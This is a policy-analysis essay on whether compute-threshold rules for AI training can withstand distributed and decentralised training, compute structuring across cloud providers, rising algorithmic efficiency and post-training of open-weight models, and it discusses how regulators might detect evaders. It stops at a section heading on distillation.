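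*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google has also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. The links between them ran at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronisation. Data centres can largely get such speeds from existing internet connections. In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, those trained with the method had an average benchmark score of 64.1%, against 64.4% for ordinary training.

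### Decentralised runs so far

Several start-ups train models over the internet on computers that many contributors provide. Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-1, Nous Research made Consilience 40B, and Pluralis Research made an 8-billion-parameter Protocol Model. Pluralis divides the model among the contributors, so no machine has to hold all of it.

A larger model, Covenant-72B, followed in 2026. Its training run was then the largest published one to use a form of DiLoCo, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). Its chips spent 94.5% of their time computing.

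| Run | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Similar to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 | No comparison from Epoch AI |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Similar to Llama 2 70B |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, longest test | 5 billion | about 3 × 10^22 | Similar to ordinary training |

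Google's results are the best evidence that distance need not reduce quality, because they compare the same model with and without the method. But the test used only about a sixteenth of Covenant-72B's compute. This estimate of the test's compute uses the standard rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, with a trillion training tokens.

INTELLECT-1 did roughly as well as one would expect for the compute it used. It looks poor for its size because it is only about as capable as a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but Epoch AI notes that the smaller model used a similar amount of compute at around the same time. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, add that these projects were mainly meant to show that such runs were possible, so their low benchmark scores may be weak evidence of the method's limits.

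Covenant-72B matches Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, so it is years behind the frontier. A rule with a low threshold would still apply to it. Its training used about half of the 10^24 FLOP at which the MIRI draft would ban a run, and 48 times the amount at which the draft requires approval. INTELLECT-1 used six times the approval threshold. Premise 3 has therefore already failed in practice for a limit this low.

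### The distance to the frontier

The largest decentralised runs that Epoch AI found by December 2025 used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4, the largest known run. Including Covenant-72B, another decentralised run, leaves this gap about the same. A ban at 10^27 FLOP would set the limit at about 2,000 times the compute of the largest decentralised runs.

Decentralised runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and a 1,000-fold gap would close in about five years. Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, or mid-2031, so it does not expect decentralised training to catch up this decade.

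The faster trend may not last. Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute, which is within the range that earlier runs had already reached, although one model is weak evidence of a slowdown. Sustaining the trend also requires contributors to supply enough chips. The largest active network that Epoch AI found, Covenant AI's Templar, had an effective speed of 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 1/300 that of a frontier data centre.

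Epoch AI uses two older projects to judge how far such networks could grow. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At that speed, a network could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is roughly GPT-4's training compute and twice the EU's threshold. The Bitcoin network runs on about $30 billion of equipment. The same investment in AI chips could support a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

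Neither project closely resembles decentralised AI training. Kryś and colleagues caution that protein simulation and AI training are very different workloads, so their speeds are not directly comparable. Bitcoin pays its participants, and it is unclear who would pay for decentralised training on that scale. Epoch AI concludes that today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. Growth at the upper end would be enough for frontier training runs, but growth at the lower end would fall far short.

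### A few large sites or many small ones

The slow progress of volunteer networks is weak evidence of what a company or government with many chips of its own could do. Kryś and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of training that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant sites. In decentralised training, many contributors supply the computers and no central body controls the run, although no project is completely decentralised yet.

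Developers have already trained frontier models across more than one data centre. Kryś and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples. The distances between the data centres are not public. Developers split training mainly because of electricity, since several sites of one or two gigawatts are easier to supply than a single site of ten. These companies can afford excellent connections. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates, according to Transformer, that Microsoft has signed fibre contracts worth more than $10 billion to link its data centres.

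Premise 3 therefore fails for a state or a large company that owns a handful of sites. With eight sites or fewer, the penalty is likely a factor of 1.5 at most, and there may be none for a large model. Such an evader could also assign its own chips to the run, whereas a volunteer network has to attract contributors, check their work and cope when they leave.

Training across thousands of small sites is much less certain to work. The efficiency loss is larger and nobody has measured it, each site has to hold a copy of the model or share one with other sites over a slow link, and somebody has to install and repair the machines at every site. Rahman estimates that developers could pass the thresholds from small sites at a cost that rises from millions of dollars at 10^24 FLOP to billions at 10^26, but this extrapolates far beyond the data used, which cover models of up to 16 billion parameters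 and 16 copies.

### Fewer large buildings, but just as many chips

Distributed training uses low-communication methods to combine chips at separate sites, but it does not reduce the number of chips needed. A developer who needs 80,000 H100s to reach 10^27 FLOP in a year still needs 80,000 if they are spread across twenty towns. Matching the quality of a model trained at a single site takes slightly or considerably more chips, depending on the factor η.

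An authority that controls the supply of chips keeps most of its influence when training is spread across many sites. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls, for example, to remain useful because companies with more chips will still be ahead. An authority that relies on satellite images or electricity records to find large buildings loses more influence, because it may have to find many modest sites and show that they are working on the same model.

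Many of the chips smuggled into China are probably in clusters of a few hundred, each too small for a frontier run. Distributed training offers a way to combine these and other undeclared chips without moving them, so getting their owners to cooperate is now a bigger obstacle than connecting the chips. Thousands of owners would have to lend their chips to the same project. A government could order them to, but a private evader would have to pay them and trust them to keep quiet.

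Distributed training may help a developer who adds chips gradually. Google's researchers imitated this by adding groups of chips for part of a training run. When the number of groups temporarily rose from 4 to 16, the run finished in 62% of the original time with the same total compute and about the same quality. A cluster that grows with each new consignment could benefit in the same way, so the chips from the steady leak described in the previous section do not all have to go to one site.

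### Compute structuring

Someone who rents chips can also divide a run among several providers, which is a form of compute structuring. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares this to structuring in finance, where a money launderer splits a large payment into several smaller ones, each too small for the bank to report.

The parts of a structured run can happen one after another, with each provider continuing to train the model from where the last one stopped. This needs no new technology, since only one group of chips works at a time. The parts can also run simultaneously. Low-communication training helps in that case, because the providers' data centres have no fast link between them.

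Splitting a training run among several compute providers does not change the developer's obligations under most training thresholds. The EU and California count all the compute that goes into a model, wherever the developer performs it. A run of 10^26 FLOP split among five providers' data centres still counts as 10^26 FLOP, though the split may prevent each provider from seeing enough to recognise the run.

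Rules about clusters are easier to evade because they often assume that the chips must be in one place. President Biden's order set minimums for a cluster's total computing speed and the speed of its internal links, so a group of smaller sites or a large site with slower links fell outside the definition. The MIRI draft closes this legal gap by counting distant chips together against the limit when they work on the same task, but inspectors still have to discover that the chips are working together.

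Providers of rented chips could supply much of that information, because they already record how many chips of each type a customer uses and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that each provider records only the use of its own chips, so nobody adds up one customer's use across several providers. The paper describes a proposal under which providers would count a customer's accumulated chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. If providers verified customers' identities and sent their counts to one regulator, the regulator could add them together.

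Seferis and Fist think such a system would probably work, as long as fewer than ten providers can host frontier runs and all of them report. They aim to make a structured run take three years or more, by which time the model would be out of date. They assume that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months, and they don't claim that the system would stop every evader.

That assumption suits a competitive market better than a strict international agreement. Under such an agreement, very long runs can be worthwhile, and a model that took three years to train might still be close to the frontier. Pooled records could be used to detect a customer who spreads a run over several cloud companies, but they also leave out chips that the developer owns, so they would not expose an undeclared stock.

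Automatic detection has a similar weakness. Ansari reports that software can identify AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy when customers cooperate. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who are trying to mislead it, and its accuracy falls when a run is spread over several providers.

### Whether compute thresholds can survive

The policy writer Dean Ball drew the strongest conclusion from these developments in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI bill, in 2024. He argued that a threshold for checking the identity of data-centre customers shows evaders how to avoid the check. They need only divide a run into parts, perhaps as few as three or four, that stay below the limit at each facility. He also thought further progress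 in decentralized training very likely, because almost everyone in AI research would benefit from it. Large companies want to pool their sites, universities to share their few hundred chips, and Chinese developers to make the most of limited hardware.

Ball admitted that the technology might never get that far. He did not know whether developers could split a run among data centres with different owners, how far apart the sites could be, or whether different types of chip could work together. All three questions now have partial answers. Volunteers on several continents have trained models with 10 billion parameters, and Google has trained models using two types of chip together and across four distant regions. None of these runs came near the 10^26 FLOP that Ball was discussing.

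Transformer presents the opposing case, drawing mostly on the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz. Only about a dozen companies own enough chips to train a frontier model, even counting all their sites together. A government can track the purchases of so few companies, and cloud providers can share information about customers who split their work between them. Anyone else would have to spend millions or billions of dollars on many small data centres, each still too big to keep secret, and connect them with fibre, which requires easily spotted construction.

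The argument about ownership is still strong for frontier runs, since distribution does not reduce the number of chips. The argument about fibre has weakened, because Google needed only 2 to 5 gigabits per second between its regions, although its model had only 12 billion parameters. The claim that the sites would be too big to hide also depends on the compute limit. It is plausible at 10^27 FLOP, but a year-long run of 10^24 FLOP needs only about 80 H100s, and many more than a dozen organisations own that many.

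Ball is right about thresholds that apply to each facility or provider separately. A regulator who wants to keep them has to add up the compute that a training run uses across facilities and providers. Heim and Pilz are right that a regulator who can do this, and who knows where most of the chips are, could still detect an attempt to train a frontier model.

Reinforcement learning could weaken the case that the chips must be in one place. In this kind of post-training, many copies of a model attempt a task, and the developer uses the scores of the attempts to update the model. The copies that generate attempts don't have to exchange gradients, and they can use a version of the model that is several updates old. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to train INTELLECT-2, starting from an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The machines that generated attempts did four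 times as much computation as those that updated the model.

If developers use a growing share of their compute for reinforcement learning, they can do more of each training run on scattered chips with slow connections. How well this works is still unclear. Kryś and colleagues cite an independent test in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though perhaps for reasons unrelated to training on scattered chips. Erdil told Transformer that researchers understand this kind of training less well than pre-training.

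## Algorithmic efficiency: when fewer chips suffice

Better training methods reduce the number of chips a run needs, whereas distributed training only lets an evader spread the same number across several sites. Premise 2, that a frontier run needs tens of thousands of chips, therefore holds only for the methods of a particular year. The same is true of premise 1, because a capability that only the largest run can reach today may need only a medium-sized run in two or three years. How soon that happens depends on how fast training efficiency improves, which researchers have estimated at anywhere from less than 2 times to 60 times a year.

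### What algorithmic efficiency measures

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of capability. If 10^24 FLOP is enough for a model that used to take 3 × 10^24, efficiency has tripled. Researchers usually state the gain as a factor per year, g. A run that needs N chips today will then need

N / g^t

chips after t years, if it lasts as long as before. *From AGI to ASI* compares the effect to owning more hardware: *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats a fixed set of chips with better algorithms as equivalent to a larger set without them. For an evader, a threefold gain is as useful as three times as many hidden chips, and customs officers cannot intercept it.

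The word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading, because the gains also come from better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses "software progress" instead for this reason.

The simplest way to measure how fast algorithmic efficiency improves is to pick a level of capability, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and see how fast that minimum falls. Few models have both a test score and a reliable compute estimate, so the trend often rests on a handful of models. Researchers can also fit a formula relating capability, compute and date to many models at once, but the result depends on whether the formula is right. Training old and new designs side by side gives a cleaner comparison, though few researchers can afford to do it at large scale.

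### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

The best-known figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and recorded how well each predicted standard samples of text. They then fitted a scaling law in which better methods act like extra parameters and extra data:

L = A / (P × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

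Here L is the prediction error, P the number of parameters, D the amount of training data and t the date in years. The rates a and b describe how quickly methods improve, and A, B, α and β are constants. Training compute is proportional to P × D, so the yearly gain in compute is a factor of e^(a + b). In the study's preferred version, the compute required for a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of 2.7 times a year, which people usually round to 3. According to Epoch AI, a later calculation with updated data widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64 times a year. The study covers only pre-training.

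Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced prediction error with a single capability score, which they derived from the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Their central values, Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, give about 6 times a year.

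The weak point is k, because estimating it requires models that one developer trained in several sizes with the same methods. Enough data were available for only three families of Meta's Llama models, 12 models in all. The estimated efficiency gain was 4 times a year for one family, 5 for another and 20 for the third. Including the uncertainty for each family, the range is 1 to 50 times a year.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest of the three headline estimates. It tracks the minimum compute needed to reach each of 12 scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, from 2023 to 2025. The median gain was 16× per year, and a weighted average was 57×, which the title rounds up. The paper's overall estimate, a judgement that also draws on other research, was 20× per year, with an 80% interval from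 2× to 200×.

One score level produced an implausible gain of 30,000 times a year. Leaving it out would cut the weighted average from 57 to about 25, so 16 or 20 is a safer summary of this work than 60. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. The author reran the analysis without them and again got a median of 16, with a weighted average of 44, and the critic withdrew the objection. Their forecasts were similar too, with the author predicting that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall by a factor of 20 in a year and the critic predicting about 13.

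| Estimate | Evidence | Gain per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction by 231 models, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores; k from three Llama families | 6× | 1–50× |
| Epoch AI | One researcher's judgement, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | Minimum compute at 12 score levels, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× | 2–200× (around 20×) |

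Lower figures have some independent support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites an estimate, based on the falling price of running models, that also gives a gain of about 3 times a year, and a guess of 4 by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that measurements of training and of running models roughly agree. But a model that is cheaper to run is not always cheaper to train.

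### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates partly measure different things. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the leading models at a given amount of compute. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Catch-up can be faster because followers know the capability is possible, often know roughly how the leader achieved it, and can train on the leader's output. MIRI measured catch-up. Ho and colleagues excluded models trained to imitate larger ones from their main estimate, because the count would omit the compute used for the larger model.

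The rate of catch-up is more relevant to a ban on a particular capability, because an evader can succeed by matching what others have already achieved. It is less useful for judging whether an evader could overtake a leading company.

Data also explains some of the disagreement. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), attributes most of the measured gains to better data. Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one public training recipe and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. At that scale, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model design by a factor of 3.7.

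Together, the two kinds of improvement multiplied efficiency by only 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Patel and Han warn that such small runs may miss gains that appear only in larger ones. They also left out synthetic data and all post-training, and acknowledge that much of the progress of the last two years came from reinforcement learning. Their result is therefore closer to a lower bound than to an estimate of total progress.

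The choice of test also affects the answer. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy target makes better methods look unimportant, since older ones can reach it with a little more compute. With a hard target, better methods seem to account for almost all of the improvement, because older ones might need enormously more compute. Developers also optimise for popular benchmarks, so a new model can match an old one's score without being as useful, which would make catch-up look faster than it is.

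Reasoning models complicate the comparison further, because a developer can use less compute for training and more to run the model. MIRI counts this as a gain in training efficiency, which is reasonable for an evader who needs only a few answers but less so for one who wants to run thousands of copies.

### From 160,000 chips to 16

Repeating the largest publicly known training run in 90 days would take about 160,000 H100s with the methods of its time. Solving the formula for the time until M chips are enough gives

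t = ln(160,000 / M) / ln g

| Gain per year | Years until 1,000 chips suffice | Years until 16 chips suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57× (small-scale experiments) | 11.3 | 20.4 |
| 3× | 4.6 | 8.4 |
| 6× | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| 16× | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 60× | 1.2 | 2.2 |

The table assumes that g stays constant and that the run still lasts 90 days. An evader willing to train for a year needs only 40,000 chips at the start, which makes every date in the table 15 months earlier if g is 3 times a year, or nine months earlier if g is 6 times a year.

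At any of the three headline rates, premise 2 stops being true within five years for a model like Grok 4, released in mid-2025. After that, a buyer of 1,000 H100s could match the model in three months. It is much less certain that 16 chips will ever be enough, because that would require a 10,000-fold gain and no estimate covers more than about a decade of progress. Epoch AI finds the highest rates hard to reconcile even with recent history. A rate of 10 times a year would imply a million-fold improvement in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two models have broadly similar designs.

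### Gains that depend on scale

Treating g as constant also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The 2024 estimate of 3 times a year implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern improvements from a small model, one at a time and then together, and could account for less than a 10-fold gain. Adding estimates from other studies still left the total below 100-fold.

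They then compared the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If this widening gap continues up to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as a typical budget for notable models in 2023, the total efficiency gain since 2012 is 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers and a better division of compute between model size and training data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

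Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have benefited large developers more than small ones. This offers little reassurance about small clusters, because the small scale in their comparison is far below what such clusters can reach. They estimate only a 20-fold gain over a decade at 10^16 FLOP, which one H100 performs in about 25 seconds. Their large scale, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, is barely above the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval for a run, and a single H100 could reach it in about 13 months. An evader with a few dozen chips is therefore well into the range where transformers have their full historical advantage.

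Scale-dependence does make the estimates in the table's lower rows and last column less reliable. Each new method applies to a run that earlier methods have already made smaller. If methods save less in smaller runs, g falls as the number of chips falls, and going from 1,000 chips to 16 takes longer than it would at a constant rate.

The past may also be a poor guide because the switch from LSTMs to transformers can happen only once. Recent transformers seem to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, simply because developers keep making them larger. Their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at twofold. An evader who starts with a transformer already has the gain from the switch and can benefit only from later improvements.

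These results all depend on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the scaling experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, and below 10^17 for LSTMs, so the results for 2023 budgets lie about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. The study also ends in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

More recent models show that efficiency gains do extend to training runs that a small evader could manage. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. It used roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the level at which the MIRI draft would ban a run. The newer model uses many more tokens to answer, so some of the compute saved in training is used up when the model runs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about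 as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI derives an efficiency gain of 2- to 5-fold per year from this comparison.

### Who has the better methods

An efficient method helps an evader only if the evader knows it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates methods shared across the industry from those specific to one developer. Shared methods improved efficiency 7.5-fold over the period it covers. Differences between developers were larger, with some needing up to 61 times as much compute as others for the same capability. A developer that far behind would need almost four years to close the gap if its efficiency tripled each year.

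This objection applies to some extent to a private group with no experienced researchers, but less to a state or an established company, which can hire people from leading laboratories. Companies such as DeepSeek have also published many of their methods. The same paper finds that technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier, where an evader who only needs to catch up would be working.

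### Whether progress would continue under a halt

Researchers made the past efficiency gains while frontier training compute was growing about fivefold a year and their own numbers were also growing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites staff growth at AI laboratories of about 140% a year since ChatGPT. An agreement that stopped both kinds of growth would probably slow the gains, even without any rule about research.

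Under a ban on large training runs, researchers may never recognise a method whose benefits appear only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect limits on compute, including legal ones, to slow the discovery of better methods as well as their use.

Two simple models show how much depends on this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) starts from the usual assumption that

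capability = A × T

where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Under a fixed limit on T, capability keeps rising for as long as A does. In the paper's alternative, better algorithms help only while T is greater than A. A limit on T would then eventually stop progress altogether, however clever the algorithms became. The paper regards the first model as wrong about the past, because progress has favoured large runs, but presents the second as an extreme case.

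The truth is probably somewhere in between, and a halt could shift it. Companies have little reason to look for methods that work best in small runs while they can buy more chips every year, but a ban would give them a strong reason. Epoch AI accepts such methods may exist but suspects they are hard to find, since nobody has found many yet. Improving the training data may be easier. Patel and Han got their largest gains by filtering text for runs that one H100 could finish in about seven hours, so a limit of 10^24 FLOP would hardly have hindered their work.

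### AI systems as researchers

AI systems that do research could raise g. Economists describe the returns to research with a number r, where doubling the total research effort so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is greater than 1 and AI systems do all the research, each improvement brings the next one sooner. Epoch AI reports that some published estimates of r are above 1 and others are below it.

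The analyses from 2026 do not settle the question. Epoch AI thinks r is higher than earlier estimates suggest, because those assumed a gain of only 3 times a year, but it also thinks a shortage of training compute would hold progress back. Epoch's author leans against a runaway acceleration, but gives something like a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold gain in a single year if AI research becomes automated. Such a gain would let two chips do the work of 160,000. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that even a leap in algorithms would bring only limited advances until developers had enough compute to exploit it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) expects data shortages to slow an acceleration without preventing it.

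For a ban, the danger begins before any such acceleration. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. If the model can do useful research, someone with a small hidden cluster could use it to improve training methods without a large training run.

### A frontier that also moves

Better methods help law-abiding developers too. If everyone uses the same ones, they multiply the evader's and the leader's effective compute by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. But the leader also keeps buying chips. Frontier compute is growing fivefold a year, so an evader with a fixed number of chips falls behind by another factor of five each year, however quickly algorithms improve.

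That is a good reply if the rule exists to preserve a lead. If it exists to keep developers below a fixed level of capability, a hidden stock of chips becomes more useful over time. Even if a tenth of the chips fail each year, a threefold annual improvement in methods means that what the stock can achieve grows 2.7-fold a year. Five thousand H100s running for a year would supply an eighth of the compute needed to match Grok 4. If no chips failed and methods improved threefold a year, they would be enough for a year-long run after less than two years of waiting. If methods improved sixfold a year, the wait would be 14 months.

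Waiting is also much safer than smuggling, because the owner can leave the chips switched off and follow published research until the planned run is short enough to risk.

### Lowering the threshold

A fixed compute threshold therefore permits more capable models every year. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues expect training methods to improve even before such an agreement takes effect, so models trained at its limit of 10^24 FLOP could be much more capable than models trained with that much compute now. The draft lets the parties change the thresholds later.

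The next table shows the effect over three years. Its last column gives the time until a year-long run on 16 H100s, the most the draft allows outside monitored facilities, could match what 10^24 FLOP achieves today.

| Gain per year | What 10^24 FLOP would be worth after three years (FLOP, today's methods) | Limit that would keep capability constant (FLOP) | Time until 16 H100s suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
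| 3× | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 18 months |
| 6× | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 11 months |
| 16× | 4.1 × 10^27 | 2.4 × 10^20 | 7 months |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a training run within the legal limit could achieve more in three years than a run with GPT-4's training compute could today. To hold capability constant, an authority has to lower both the limit on training and the limit on unmonitored clusters. If it lowered only the training limit, an evader would not need to hide any extra chips.

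Nobody knows how fast to lower compute thresholds. Epoch AI's interval for gains in algorithmic efficiency, 2 to 50 times a year, implies a total gain of between 8 and 125,000 times after three years, so a treaty cannot sensibly fix a schedule in advance. The authority could instead test the best models that developers train below the threshold, and lower it when those models become too capable. But by then at least one such model would exist, and an evader may have trained another.

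Lower limits also affect many more people. At 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP, a single H100 would exceed the limit in less than five months, so the rule would cover small companies and university departments that pose no obvious danger. According to Barnett, controlling compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Well before that, inspectors would have to monitor personal computers, which Shavit considered unacceptable.

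As compute gets cheaper, more companies cross a fixed reporting threshold such as California's 10^26 FLOP, including some far behind the leaders. A legislature that wants reports only from the leading companies would have to raise the threshold, even though models of any given size are becoming more capable.

### Restricting research

The other option is to slow the improvement. The MIRI draft would prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues propose enforcing this through methods including interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft, thinks governments probably need some restriction of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months.

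He also notes that researchers could evade enforcement by moving to countries that refuse to cooperate. States that keep inspectors out of military data centres may also keep them out of secret research programmes, and a state without such a programme would find it hard to prove that it has none. However, fairly few people can meaningfully advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit many of them secretly. This would help enforcement less if AI systems could do the research.

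A ban on efficiency research would be hard to define. If it covered only new model designs, it would miss most of the gain that Patel and Han measured, which came from selecting better text. Many companies do similar work for ordinary products, so a rule broad enough to cover it would be costly and hard to enforce. A ban would also sacrifice benefits of this research, such as cheaper services and lower electricity use. And it couldn't remove methods that are already public, so an evader behind the frontier could keep catching up for some time.

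A restriction on research can be worthwhile even if it only slows progress, because the threshold then doesn't have to fall as fast. If algorithmic efficiency improved by 35% a year, 16 H100s would take more than five years to match what 10^24 FLOP achieves today, compared with 18 months if it tripled every year. The 160,000-chip run would still need more than 1,000 chips after 16 years. The authority would have more time to find hidden chips, and could leave universities and small companies alone for longer before it had to lower the limits again.

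## Small clusters that start from an existing model

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model from scratch, but an evader can save far more compute by starting from a model someone else has already trained. Premise 1 is that the capabilities a rule targets come only from frontier runs. That may be true of the first model to reach a given capability. Afterwards, anyone with a copy can run it, train it further or use its outputs to train another model, and each of these can take far fewer chips than the original run.

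### Training a model and running it

Running a trained model, or inference, takes less compute than training mainly because it involves fewer tokens. By the usual rules of thumb, training takes six FLOP per active parameter for each token and inference takes two, only a threefold difference. But DeepSeek-V3 processed 14.8 trillion tokens in training, while a long answer has only a few thousand.

Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips needs only a few to run one copy. Those chips mainly need enough memory to hold the model. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on 13 H100s. The MIRI draft allows unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, so an owner could run one of the best open models without breaking the agreement or declaring anything.

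Such a cluster could serve a small group, but not a large public. Chips generate text less efficiently than they train models. At an assumed 10% utilisation, sixteen H100s running a model like DeepSeek-V3 would produce about 20,000 tokens a second, enough for 400 simultaneous answers at 50 tokens a second each. A million simultaneous answers would take about 40,000 H100s, so an evader would still need a very large cluster to run a huge automated workforce. For widely used systems, total inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*.

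### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The easiest starting point is an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s would need about 29 years to do that much computation. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, Kimi K2.5 scores 148 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scores 150.

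Recent estimates of the lag between the best open and closed models range from three to seven months.

| Estimate | Capability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

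The average general lag corresponded to about 7 points on the index in Epoch AI's 2025 analysis and 8 points in 2026, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The two most recent figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, matched a four-month-old closed model on narrow cyber tasks and a seven-month-old one on longer exercises. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) thought GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open model at its release, but rated it significantly below the best closed American models. Both findings can be true because closed models had improved a great deal in those few months.

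Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The private results could exaggerate the gap, however, if testers used outside hosts that ran the open models badly. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities in May 2026. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks. Amodei's estimate covered only cyber capabilities, but the release makes a year look like a high estimate of the lag.

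The lag also depends on companies continuing to publish their weights. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases and that Meta has wavered, while Baidu moved towards open release with one of its models. If the leading open developers all stopped, an evader would have to use older models or steal newer ones.

### Post-training

An evader who starts from a suitable existing model needs only enough compute for the remaining improvement. The inequality then uses this much smaller amount instead of the compute for training the whole model.

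DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by post-training V3, gives a rough idea of how much less compute a developer needs when starting from an existing model. Epoch AI puts R1's total training compute at 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and V3's reported figures imply 3.7 × 10^24. That leaves 3 × 10^23 FLOP for post-training, less than a tenth of the total. This figure is only a hint, because the error in either estimate could be as large as the difference between them. If the figure is about right, 100 H100s could do the post-training in 90 days at 40% utilisation, compared with about 1,200 for V3 itself. Reinforcement learning usually achieves lower utilisation, so the real number for post-training would be higher, perhaps 200 or more.

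Post-training also takes skill and can fail, as it may have done with INTELLECT-2.

### Distillation

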